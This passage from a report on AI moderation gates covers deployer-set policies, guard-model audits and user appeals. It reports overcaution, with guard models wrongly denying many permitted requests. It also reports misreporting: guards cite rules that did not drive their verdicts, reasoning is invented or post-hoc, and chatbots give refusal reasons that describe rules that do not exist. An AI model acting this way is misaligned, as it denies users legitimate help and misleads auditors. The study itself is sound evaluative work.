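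Song and colleagues' own model had an F1 of 86.8 on policies from the families it had trained on, but only 67.0 on policies held back from training. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 on those unfamiliar policies, 74.2, but a lower Policy Shift Score, 55.9 compared with 70.4. A deployer with unusual rules therefore can't assume that the specialized model is better overall.

Song and colleagues labelled their data using something close to a decomposed gate. Three models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. The majority answers were recorded, and simple programmed rules turned them into a verdict for each policy. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. Because the recorded facts stayed the same across policies, an auditor could trace any change in verdict to the rule responsible. PolicyShiftGuard itself skips the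 factual questions and produces a verdict directly, which takes about a sixth of a second but leaves no record of the facts.

Ant's *SingGuard* team tested rules that arrive with each request, and separated new bans from lifted ones. The table compares its most deliberate mode with a general model of the same size:

| What the deployer's rules did | *SingGuard* correct | Qwen3-VL-8B correct |
|---|---|---|
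| Banned something normally safe | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Allowed something normally unsafe | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Kept something unsafe banned | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Kept something safe allowed | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Average | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The training made the model better at enforcing bans but no better at lifting them. It still missed 43% of the new bans and blocked 28% of the normally unsafe items that the deployer's rules allowed. If that second rate held for text on a comedy site, deleting the rule against crude jokes would still leave more than a quarter of them blocked. The deliberate mode took 7.28 seconds per item, while a mode that reasons only about uncertain cases took 0.67 seconds and averaged 73.8%, so most deployers would have little reason to use the slower one.

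In both experiments, the text of the rule changed. Permission can also change while the rule stays the same, as when a manager withdraws an employee's authority to issue refunds. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with AI agents, which act for users by moving money or editing records. Each of its 50 scenarios placed one operation in four contexts, two with valid permission and two without. A guardrail that judged the operation by its content alone would get half of the contexts wrong.

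On the 160 test cases, the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, included as a control because it can't take a policy as input, allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A list of harmful topics doesn't cover a forbidden refund, because a refund isn't violent or obscene.

Safeguard did much worse on 1,215 requests under formal access rules from two public software projects. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests and wrongly approved 12 of the 448 forbidden ones. In one case it refused to show Diana an expense claim she had submitted. The rules treated every submitter as an editor and every editor as a viewer, but the model failed to combine the two rules. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, got 99.1% of these requests right, so the rules weren't too hard for a language model. Deployers should probably leave rules this precise to ordinary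 software, which supplied the correct answers for the test.

Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent refusals were failures to produce a usable verdict. When they asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured review, 117 to 124 of its 160 replies had no such verdict, and the system blocked the operation each time. A deployer that counted only blocked operations would have thought the guardrail was very good at stopping forbidden ones. Forcing the model to use a fixed output format solved the problem and raised the number of permitted operations that went through from 10–13 to 68–69 out of 80.

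### Leaving the choice to users

A deployer can also give users some of its control. The social network Bluesky does this by separating labels from actions. Bluesky's moderators and independent services called labelers attach labels to posts and accounts. Each user decides which independent labelers to follow and, for many labels, whether to hide the post, show it behind a warning or show it normally. Two people can therefore see the same post differently without Bluesky having to change its rules, though Bluesky can still remove a post for everyone.

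Letting readers choose their own labelers suits offense and custom well, because the person choosing is the one who would be offended. It could also improve on a single culture score like FanarGuard's, which treats Arabic-speaking societies as one audience. A religious group in Doha and a newspaper in Beirut could each publish a labeler, and readers could choose between them or ignore both.

Bluesky's arrangement works less well for a chatbot in some respects. Its labels apply to posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot has to decide whether to write something. The user is also not always the right person to choose the settings. A child could switch off a label that a parent relies on, and someone asking how to grow a pathogen would switch off any warning about it. Users should therefore be able to change settings only within the limits the deployer sets for its audience, and never below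 the fixed floor.

### Too loose or too tight

Both ways of giving deployers control let them loosen too much, often by accident. Google suggests that a developer writing video game dialogue might loosen its filter for dangerous content. But that filter also covers instructions for self-harm. A studio that turned it off so its villains could talk about murder would also lose the filter's check on players who ask how to hurt themselves, though the model might well refuse them anyway.

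A deployer can accidentally weaken a safety check by leaving a risk out of its written policy. SingGuard may label a risk safe if the active policy doesn't mention it, which is correct behavior for a model that follows the deployer's rules. If a comedy site's policy covered jokes but not weapons, SingGuard could label a bomb recipe safe. The provider can prevent this by checking for danger separately, whatever the deployer's policy covers.

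It is harder for a provider to stop deployers from tightening filters too far, and the provider has less reason to try, because the harm falls mostly on the deployer's own users. A clinic that set Google's sexual content filter to its strictest level might block questions about contraception. If it did the same with every filter, the false alarms would add up. A customer who finds an app too strict can usually switch to another, but a patient, a pupil or an employee may have no choice of assistant. Excessive strictness can also reduce protection. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet repeated false denials may disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions than necessary.

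They propose that the deployer list permitted requests before choosing a configuration. Every later change must still allow those requests as well as block the forbidden ones, and a newly allowed request can't make up for one that becomes blocked. Their experiment showed why this is needed, since adding Safeguard as a second reviewer behind Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests. The clinic could list a dozen ordinary questions about contraception and run them whenever it moved a slider, edited its policy or switched models.

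## Whether the recorded reason is the real one

A clinic that tests its assistant with a dozen questions about contraception can discover that the gate refuses one of them. To learn why, an auditor, who might work for the clinic, the provider or a regulator, has to read the gate's log. Separate judgments about harm and norms will help the auditor only if the log is complete and the reasons in it are the ones that produced the refusals.

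### What the log has to contain

Suppose a comedian in Glasgow asks a comedy site's assistant, in Scots, for a crude ethnic joke, and the gate refuses. The table shows what two designs might record, based on invented numbers and the weights from the earlier threshold examples.

| Entry | Single-score log | Decomposed log | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Provider's version 12 | Provider's version 12; site's version 3 | Provider; site |
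| Scores | Unsafe: 1.6 | Danger: 0.004; offense: 0.6; illegality: no entry for the UK | Guard model, named with its version |
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.01 for danger alone; 1 for the total | Provider |
| Combining rule | None | 100 × danger + 2 × offense | Provider; the site kept the standard weights |
| Action | Refuse | Refuse | Provider's default |

Both logs show that the gate followed its threshold, but only the decomposed log shows that the comedy site is blocking its own product. The site never changed the standard weights. It can fix the problem itself by giving offense no weight, which would lower the total to 0.4 and allow the comedian's joke.

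The single-score log also can't show whether refusals for offense fall more heavily on one group. Suppose the gate refuses 50 of 1,000 requests in Scots and 50 of 1,000 in standard English, but offense accounts for 40 of the Scots refusals and only 10 of the English ones, with danger accounting for the rest. The log would show the equal totals but not the difference in reasons. That difference could mean the guard model misclassifies Scots as rude, or that Scots speakers asked for more crude jokes. The auditor could tell which by sending the same requests in both dialects and comparing the offense scores.

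A policy's version number has to lead to its exact wording, because wording alone can change a verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four small commercial models whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. They then reworded the policy, and human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Some rewordings changed the verdict in up to 9.1% more cases than rerunning the same prompt did. For three of the four models, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front. Weng and colleagues also want testers to disclose the exact model version, the date and the method for extracting a verdict from the model's reply. A refusal log needs the same details, since a change in any of them could explain why the gate answered a request in May and refused it in June.

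### Taking the rule away

Even a complete log can contain the wrong reason for a decision. A label causes a decision if a different label would have led to a different decision. But a model can also reach its decision in some other way and attach a plausible label to it, and the log entry would look the same.

US lenders face a similar problem when they tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The paper argues that anyone testing whether an explanation is faithful has to choose what to compare and justify that choice by the explanation's purpose. For a refusal, an auditor could delete the rule that the gate cited or replace it with one that allows the request.

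Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested guard models that read a list of rules along with the text. For items that broke a rule, they deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom policies, did so only 36% of the time.

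The order of the rules also affected DynaGuard's accuracy, although it shouldn't have. On another test of 2,000 items, shuffling the rules lowered accuracy from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%.

The deletion test appears to use DynaBench, since its F1 scores match those the paper reports for that benchmark. DynaBench items come with an average of 13.8 rules, so another rule may forbid the same conduct, and "unsafe" would then still be the correct verdict after the deletion. Qwen3-4B's 64% is also less impressive than it looks. Its F1 with all the rules present was only 26.9, so it probably missed most violations to begin with, and a lenient guard is more likely to answer "safe" after a deletion. DynaGuard's low figure is harder to discount.

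### The right clause and the wrong verdict

Li and colleagues designed a guard model, LPG, to tie each verdict to a rule. It reasons in ten internal steps that it never puts into words, then writes a short result such as "unsafe, policy 3". They trained it on about 40,000 examples with constantly changing lists of rules, so that it couldn't rely on a rule's position. They say the rule number lets operators and users audit and contest a decision. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B.

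In August 2026, an outside group published a harder test of the clause numbers. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of rules and pairs of scenarios in which each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other. In one example, a rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A dormant retail account holding $2,500 is over the limit. The partner rule swaps the two limits, so the same account qualifies.

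LPG received 200 violations, each with the rule it broke and four irrelevant rules from other fields. It flagged 182 of the violations. The table shows what happened to those verdicts when the list of rules changed.

| Change to the list | Should the verdict become "safe"? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the broken rule | Yes | 44.5% |
| Replace it with its permissive partner | Yes | 7.1% |
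| Add more irrelevant rules | No | 2.7% |

LPG still cited the correct position of the broken rule 91% to 95% of the time. An auditor with only the log would see "unsafe, policy 3", find that policy 3 covers dormant bank accounts, and conclude that LPG had applied it. But in 169 of the 182 cases, LPG would have returned "unsafe" even if policy 3 had allowed the account.

Citing the right rule was easy here because the irrelevant rules came from other fields. A guard that matched a story about a bank to the only rule about banks would do well without comparing any amounts. Reaching the right verdict was much harder because the verdict often depended on one number. LPG may be bad at such comparisons, and it might do better with a plain rule against ethnic jokes. Still, the result shows that citing the correct rule is not evidence that the guard applied it correctly.

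A control experiment suggests that reasoning in writing helps a model apply these rules. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than chance when it had to answer in one word. When it could reason step by step, it got all four combinations of rule and scenario right in about three-quarters of the sets. This control used one prompt and only 40 of the 200 sets, and the reasoning version used more computing power. The lightweight detector that Sadhu and colleagues proposed also did not take the rules into account.

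Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The group found that a program that counted words and never saw the policy could do well on four of seven public compliance tests. It could predict the answer from the stories alone, much as a story about a company hiding a data leak sounds like a violation under any rule.

Two months later, in *Verdict Without the Rule*, the same group (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) removed, replaced or reversed the rules in 20 fields, from data protection to platform policies. Removing the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts across five models. The four general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of cases with the rule, and within four percentage points of that without it. Asking them to quote the relevant clause first didn't reliably help, and it made one model slightly worse.

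The models may not have needed the rule in most of these cases, which would make that result less damning than it looks. The group therefore looked at the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 of these, out of roughly 3,900. In these cases, swapping in an unrelated rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. That figure is high partly because the group had selected cases in which the verdict depended on the rule. The standard prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, which sometimes removed the part that mattered.

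Other evidence suggests that models do respond to rules. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". Their sample contained many borderline cases, where a policy's strictness matters most. An auditor should therefore test a gate on cases where the verdict depends on the rule, such as the same joke under a policy that allows it and one that forbids it. Even many bomb recipes would reveal little, because a guard would probably block them regardless of the policy.

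### Reasons written in words

Some guard models explain their decisions in writing, which seems to give an auditor more than a clause number would. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. OpenAI chose not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning. It considers the reasoning important for understanding how the models classify content, and it has joined other laboratories in urging developers to consider whether their training choices make reasoning harder to monitor.

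The auditor of the Glasgow refusal might therefore read that the site bans all jokes about nationality, when its policy contains no such ban. Software can catch some of these errors by requiring the model to quote the policy and checking that the quoted words appear in it. The check won't detect cases where the model quotes a real clause that had no effect on the verdict.

A model may also settle on its verdict before it writes the reasoning, even when the reasoning appears first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had a guard model write its reasoning again five times, with some randomness, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning may be largely an afterthought. That is possible, but different arguments can also lead to the same correct answer, especially in easy cases. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*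 (2026) reports that a small classifier that writes no reasoning performed about as well as a far larger model that does. The paper suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, which would fit with the large gain from reasoning on the paired bank rules.

Sometimes a guard's explanation contradicts its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement when the reasoning identifies a danger but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe". In over-enforcement, a guard might write that the comedian's joke is crude but harmless and within the policy, and then block it.

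Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives a text, a list of risks and the correct verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. A judge model scores each example on whether the reasoning applies the policy and whether the verdict follows from it, and the team trains its guard on the high-scoring examples. In the second, the team finds the internal components most involved in writing the reasoning and in choosing the verdict, and trains the guard to keep the relationship between these components' activity as it is in the best examples.

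The larger of Wang and colleagues' two guards reached an average F1 of 81.6 on five tests of prompts, compared with 80.8 for GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guard that also reasons in writing. Its consistency score was 9.36 out of 10, up from 8.39 for the untrained model. DPO, a standard method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, scored higher for consistency, at 9.65, but had a lower F1 of 80.7. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods improve consistency only on the surface. Their consistency score can't show whether this is true, because the judge sees only the text, the reasoning and the verdict. A guard that chose its verdict at once and then wrote a good justification would get the top score. The training examples were produced in much the same way, by a model that had already been given the answer, and so were LPG's. Wang and colleagues report no test that removes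 a rule to see whether the verdict changes.

The method should still be useful to an operator, since an explanation that contradicts the verdict helps nobody. But the method doesn't give an auditor a reason to trust an explanation that agrees with the verdict.

A decomposed gate also needs a separate answer to each question, which a written explanation may not provide. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model that accepts custom policies, writes one overall analysis and then lists only the rules that the text broke.

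### Letting the labels decide

A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by not letting the guard model choose the action. The model supplies the labels, and a short program that anyone with access can read turns them into an action. For the comedy site, the program might work like this:

1. If danger is over 0.01, refuse.
2. If the legality table has an entry for this request in the user's country, refuse and name the law.
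3. If 100 × danger + 2 × offense is over 1, take the action the site has chosen for such cases.
4. Otherwise, answer.

The labels now cause the action, because the program has no other input. An auditor can rerun it on the logged scores to check that every action matches, then remove one score at a time to see which ones mattered. Without its offense score, the Glasgow request totals 0.4 and the gate answers it. The total is 1.2 without the danger score, and the gate still refuses. Offense was therefore necessary and sufficient for the refusal. For request C in the earlier examples, neither score was enough alone, so the log should give both reasons.

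*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for images. The system breaks a written rule into yes-or-no checks and a program that combines them. One example is the British code for gambling advertisements, which until 2022 prohibited advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults. The new version prohibits any that appeal strongly to children, however much they appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit the risk. The system passed a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot under the old rule and rejected it under the new one, and a reader can see which check changed the result.

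On Meta's rules for social media, the system wrongly reported violations in 2.0% of cases, compared with 12.1% when the same model read the rules and gave a verdict. It also caught 70% of real violations, up from 16.5%, so the improvement didn't come from flagging less. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with AI agents that could unlock things. Models given the full policy sometimes unlocked when they shouldn't have, even though they had nearly always looked up the disqualifying fact first. A fixed rule that read the same kind of facts made no such mistakes.

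Fixed rules work best when the facts are clear. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested them only on violations they can reliably detect, such as a ticket cancellation the user isn't entitled to. No program can calculate whether a joke is offensive or a cartoon has "strong appeal" to children, so a model or a person has to supply those scores. Kim and colleagues' system still missed 30% of violations of Meta's rules, and it can't catch anything the written rule leaves out.

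The program also controls only some refusals, since the chatbot may still refuse because of its own training. The log therefore has to record what the user actually received.

Most importantly, the labels can be wrong, and a program that relies on them will act on the wrong ones too. When gpt-oss-safeguard applied several policies at once in OpenAI's test, it got at least one label wrong in more than half of the cases. The labels may also overlap. For example, a guard model might raise its danger score because of a swear word. An auditor can test for this by removing the swear word and checking that the offense score falls while the danger score stays the same.

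To do this, she needs the text of at least some requests, so the provider has to keep words that users may have thought were private. She could then translate the Glasgow comedian's request into standard English and send it again. If the offense score fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the total would be 0.8 and the system would write his joke. The original log would have correctly recorded offense as the cause of the refusal, but the guard model would have scored the request as more offensive than it was.

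## Telling users why and letting them appeal

The Glasgow comedian never sees the gate's log. If he reads only that his request is unsafe, he can't tell that his dialect raised the offense score, or that the comedy site could let the joke through by changing one weight. He may complain to the wrong company, or tone down a joke that would have passed in standard English.

### What a refused user can argue

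The argument that could reverse a refusal depends on its ground:

| Ground | What the user could argue | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Facts about purpose and setting, such as work in an approved laboratory | The provider |
| Illegality | The law: the wrong country, a repealed statute, an exception | Whoever applied the law, provider or deployer |
| Offense | Context: the joke is for a character, and the audience chose crude comedy | The deployer |
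| Local custom | This audience has different expectations | The deployer |
| Provider's own terms | The request falls outside the rule, or the user has permission | The provider |

An argument that answers one ground for refusal usually doesn't answer another. The activist in Sydney can show that Australian law permits her flyer, but that won't help if the gate refused because of the risk to protesters in Bangkok.

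According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what organizations should write down about disputed decisions, a person challenging a decision needs something specific to dispute, such as the evidence, the decision-maker's authority, or the rule and its application. They also need to know where to send the challenge and on what grounds it will be heard.

A bare "unsafe" gives her almost none of this. She can say the verdict is wrong, point to similar requests that the gate answered, and ask for a second look. But she can't argue that a law doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't know a law was involved. Her best option is to answer every objection she can think of. The activist would have to explain Australian law, deny any violent intent and defend the flyer's tone, and she might reveal her travel plans to answer an objection nobody had raised.

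A notice that gives only one of the reasons for a refusal can also mislead. If a request was refused as both illegal and too dangerous, a user who is told only about the law could win an appeal on that point and still get no answer.

### The European rule for social media

Social media users in the European Union already have a right to some of this information under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires companies that host users' content to send a statement of reasons when they restrict it. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must cite the legal ground if it considers the content illegal, or the contractual ground if the content breaks its terms and conditions. It must also explain why the content falls under that ground and tell the user how to seek redress.

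Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform, which must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, normally for free. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

The Act thus separates law from contract, a coarser division than the five grounds. Danger, offense and custom all count as contractual once a company writes them into its terms. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kaushal and colleagues estimate that the contractual share is above 99.8% in the Transparency Database, the public collection of statements of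 reasons that the Act requires. They suggest that a company's own terms are easier to invoke than statutes that differ between member states.

Platforms' terms also ban fraud and incitement to violence, so these figures don't mean that platforms mostly police taste. A user who learns that a decision was based on the platform's terms knows not to argue about the law, but she still doesn't know whether to argue about facts or context.

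Each statement in the database also has one of 17 categories, but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) found in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that these overlap, so they don't sort decisions by ground, which would fill that gap. The catch-all category for other breaches of a provider's terms has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, although there is a separate category for protecting minors. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so both categories apply and the platform has no rule for choosing between them.

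They also had GPT-4.1 sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the categories, and 21.4% of its assignments went to the catch-all. That result is weak evidence, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the catch-all assignments in a small sample. The overlap in the list itself is better evidence. Ranucci and colleagues describe the categories as a list of harms applied to rules that aren't all about harm, and recommend more mandatory fields that record the kind of rule enforced. A user could learn from such a field whether to argue about facts or context.

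### Reasons that explain little

Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. The database has a field for the legal ground of a decision about illegal content, and Kaushal and colleagues found in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that 67% of AliExpress's entries in that field read "Illegal Content". Groesch and colleagues, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, found that nearly half of the platforms they analyzed gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category.

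*Record Sufficiency* closely examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, nearly all from a single day in November 2026. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. Some restated the rule or described the review process. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which would pass any software check for blanks. A better statement, about a browser extension, named two permissions that the extension requested but didn't use, so its developer would know what to fix or dispute.

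None of the 25 statements mentioned a way to appeal, but the public database has no field for appeals, and the statements sent to users may well mention one. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before the study's author checked the grades. Under a stricter reading, 24 statements, rather than 18, would have lacked an adequate explanation.

Designers of a refusal gate should therefore not treat a filled-in reason code as an explanation. From the code "offense", the comedian can work out what kind of argument to make in his appeal, but he also needs to know which words or which rule led to the refusal.

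### How appeals turn out

Users win a large share of their appeals. According to the European Commission, over two years platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or almost 50 million. This isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, since people mostly appeal those they believe are wrong.

The outside bodies overturn platforms' decisions even more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, issued about 10,300 decisions on disputes with social media companies in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, or 72% of the total, the platform never supplied the content and the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they show only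 that the platform didn't supply the content.

The centre's figures for removed content allow a rough comparison between grounds. This table groups its policy areas by whether they mainly concern danger or offense, and counts only cases in which it saw the content:

| Policy areas | Removals reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly danger: restricted goods, dangerous organizations, violence and crime, fraud, self-harm | 207 | 62% |
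| Mainly offense: nudity, hate speech, graphic content, harassment | 360 | 47% |

Someone who expects judgments of offense to be less reliable might have predicted the opposite. Hate speech and harassment could also count as dangers, but counting hate speech as one still leaves a gap of 57% to 47%. The comparison can't show that platforms judge danger worse, because users chose which removals to dispute and platforms chose which content to hand over. It does suggest that a provider shouldn't deny appeals on danger just because danger seems more objective.

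An appeal can change the action taken as well as the verdict. A Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so. Similarly, a comedian who appealed an AI system's refusal might get his joke with a warning attached.

The reason a platform gives for removing content also determines where a user can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies and doesn't accept disputes about illegal content. A user who doesn't know whether content was removed under the law or the platform's terms can't tell whether the centre would hear their case.

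Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a remedy. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms ended up handling content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok but about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so the body is reporting on its own success. In cases about restricted content that the platform was expected to supply, 66% of decisions were based on missing information. An appeal against a chatbot's refusal would have the same problem if the provider had deleted the request.

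### Who asked for the restriction

A statement can name the rule without revealing who invoked it. If a government reported a post under a platform's own rules instead of a national law, the user would see an ordinary breach of the terms. The Oversight Board addressed this in Öcalan's Isolation, a case about an Instagram post on the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It recommended that Meta tell users the specific reason for a removal, including whether a government had requested it and whether the post allegedly broke Meta's Community Standards or local law. Meta implemented the recommendation in 2024 and published evidence that users had received these reasons.

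Meta could do this because its systems record why they removed a post. When a chatbot refuses in its own words, the reason it gives is also generated text, and the Board found in its 2026 test that such reasons can describe rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president. In one reply, it wrote that it couldn't target specific world leaders and that "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused flyers about Xi Jinping, it wrote that it didn't produce material attacking world leaders, but it too produced all five about Trump.

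Giving a user a false reason for a refusal can hinder an appeal more than giving no reason. A user who believes the model treats all leaders alike may accept the refusal as fair. If she complains, she will argue against a policy that nobody at the company wrote. She could expose the inconsistency by asking for a flyer about a different leader, but most people would have no reason to try.

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to give users a clear notice when a law, a company policy, a government request or informal government pressure causes a refusal or changes an answer. The notice should identify the restriction and the jurisdiction. For the Thai flyer, the service might tell the user that it withheld the text in Thailand under the country's lèse-majesté law. OpenAI's promise to explain what ChatGPT omits for legal reasons covers part of this, but not political pressure that never becomes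 a legal demand.

A gate with a legality table could produce such a notice automatically, because the entry already lists the statute and the country. A company can't do the same for a refusal that its model learned from training data, since it may not know the cause. An honest notice in that case would say that the model declined and that the company has no record of a rule requiring it to. The user could then appeal by asking the company to either identify a rule or correct the model. The software around the model should write the notice from its own records, so that the model can't invent a policy.

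### Chatbots under the Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with this designation. They include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

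These duties don't give a refused user a right to a reason or an appeal. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. It based the designation on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

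Lawyers disagree about whether chatbots are also hosting services. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function qualifies because it stores users' feedback. If so, Article 17 might cover a decision to block a customized chatbot that a user had published. It fits an ordinary refusal badly, because it concerns content that a user supplied, while a refusal withholds text that the model would have written. Treating that text as the user's content could also let the company avoid liability for it. The Next Web points out that the platform label brings a safe harbor protecting companies from liability for other people's material, and that applying the label to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's.

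The Act could still help indirectly. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as a system related to search. Approved researchers can request data to study these risks, so they might ask how often the service refuses political requests and on what basis. This would not directly help the activist in Sydney or the comedian in Glasgow, since neither lives in the EU.

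### What AI companies offer

Today, users can mostly just try again or send feedback. When a conversation has been switched to a weaker model, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises users to edit an earlier message before retrying, because the original request can trigger the classifier again if it stays in the conversation. Users can also press "Send feedback" to report a wrong block. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reconsider the blocked request.

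Verified access is the closest thing to an appeal against a refusal based on danger, because applicants can supply facts about who they are and what they do. However, Anthropic is also working on classifiers that use "trust signals" from a user's account. A user who is treated more strictly because of such a signal can't correct it unless Anthropic discloses what it was.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let people appeal account suspensions. A suspension is a decision about a person's conduct over time, and a successful appeal restores access without settling whether the model should have answered any particular request. The comedy site is probably the most useful contact for the comedian, but he couldn't tell that from his screen unless the provider gave the site the reason for the refusal and the site showed it to him.

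### How people take a refusal

People tend to dislike unexplained refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes a study by Wester and colleagues in which users often found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that gave information or suggested something else. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that users generally prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives.

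Zheng and colleagues compared a wider range of replies in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). They had GPT-4o write five responses to each query:

| Response | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A plain no |
| Explained refusal | A no with a reason |
| Redirection | A move to something else |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable detail, and no statement of refusal |
| Full compliance | The requested answer |

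Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study viewed direct refusals more negatively than partial compliance. This supports OpenAI's safe-completion approach as a way to keep users satisfied, but partial compliance also makes the system's decisions harder to appeal. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an illusion of compliance. Users may prefer it partly because they don't notice what is missing, and someone who doesn't know that the system withheld something can't contest it. A vaccine researcher might take a vague answer as the limit of the model's knowledge and never apply for verified access. Adding one sentence that says the answer is deliberately general, and why, would solve this, though it might make the answer less popular.

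These studies measured how people felt about a reply. They didn't test whether an explanation helped anyone overturn a mistaken refusal. A reply that confidently cited an invented policy could still score well on satisfaction.

### Volume, delay and bad actors

Appeals would be expensive if people had to review them all. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day and its classifier refuses 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If users appealed only 1% of those 500,000 refusals, the provider would receive 5,000 appeals a day. In just over two days, it would receive as many as Appeals Centre Europe decided in a year. Users could also appeal the model's own refusals, which would add to the total.

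Many of those appeals would have no merit. In a personal analysis of platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. But platforms overturned roughly four in ten appealed decisions in the same period, so a provider that discouraged appeals would lose many valid ones too.

Delay matters even more for a chatbot. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which may be tolerable for a deleted photograph but not for a script due on Friday. A formal appeal would be useful mainly by helping users with a recurring need, such as laboratories, or by correcting a rule for later users.

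Some dispute bodies have a quicker step that would suit chatbots better. They first send the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision without a ruling. Eder and colleagues report that this settled 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A chatbot could do something similar within seconds by asking the user for the missing fact and running the gate again.

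The ground for refusal determines how far the gate can rely on the user's reply. If the comedian falsely claims that a joke is for a script, the result is one more crude joke, but a false claim to work in a high-security laboratory could lead to an epidemic. The user's word is therefore often enough when the concern is offense, but when it is danger to third parties, the provider needs evidence it can check. Claims about location fall in between, since the activist could say she was in Sydney while in Bangkok.

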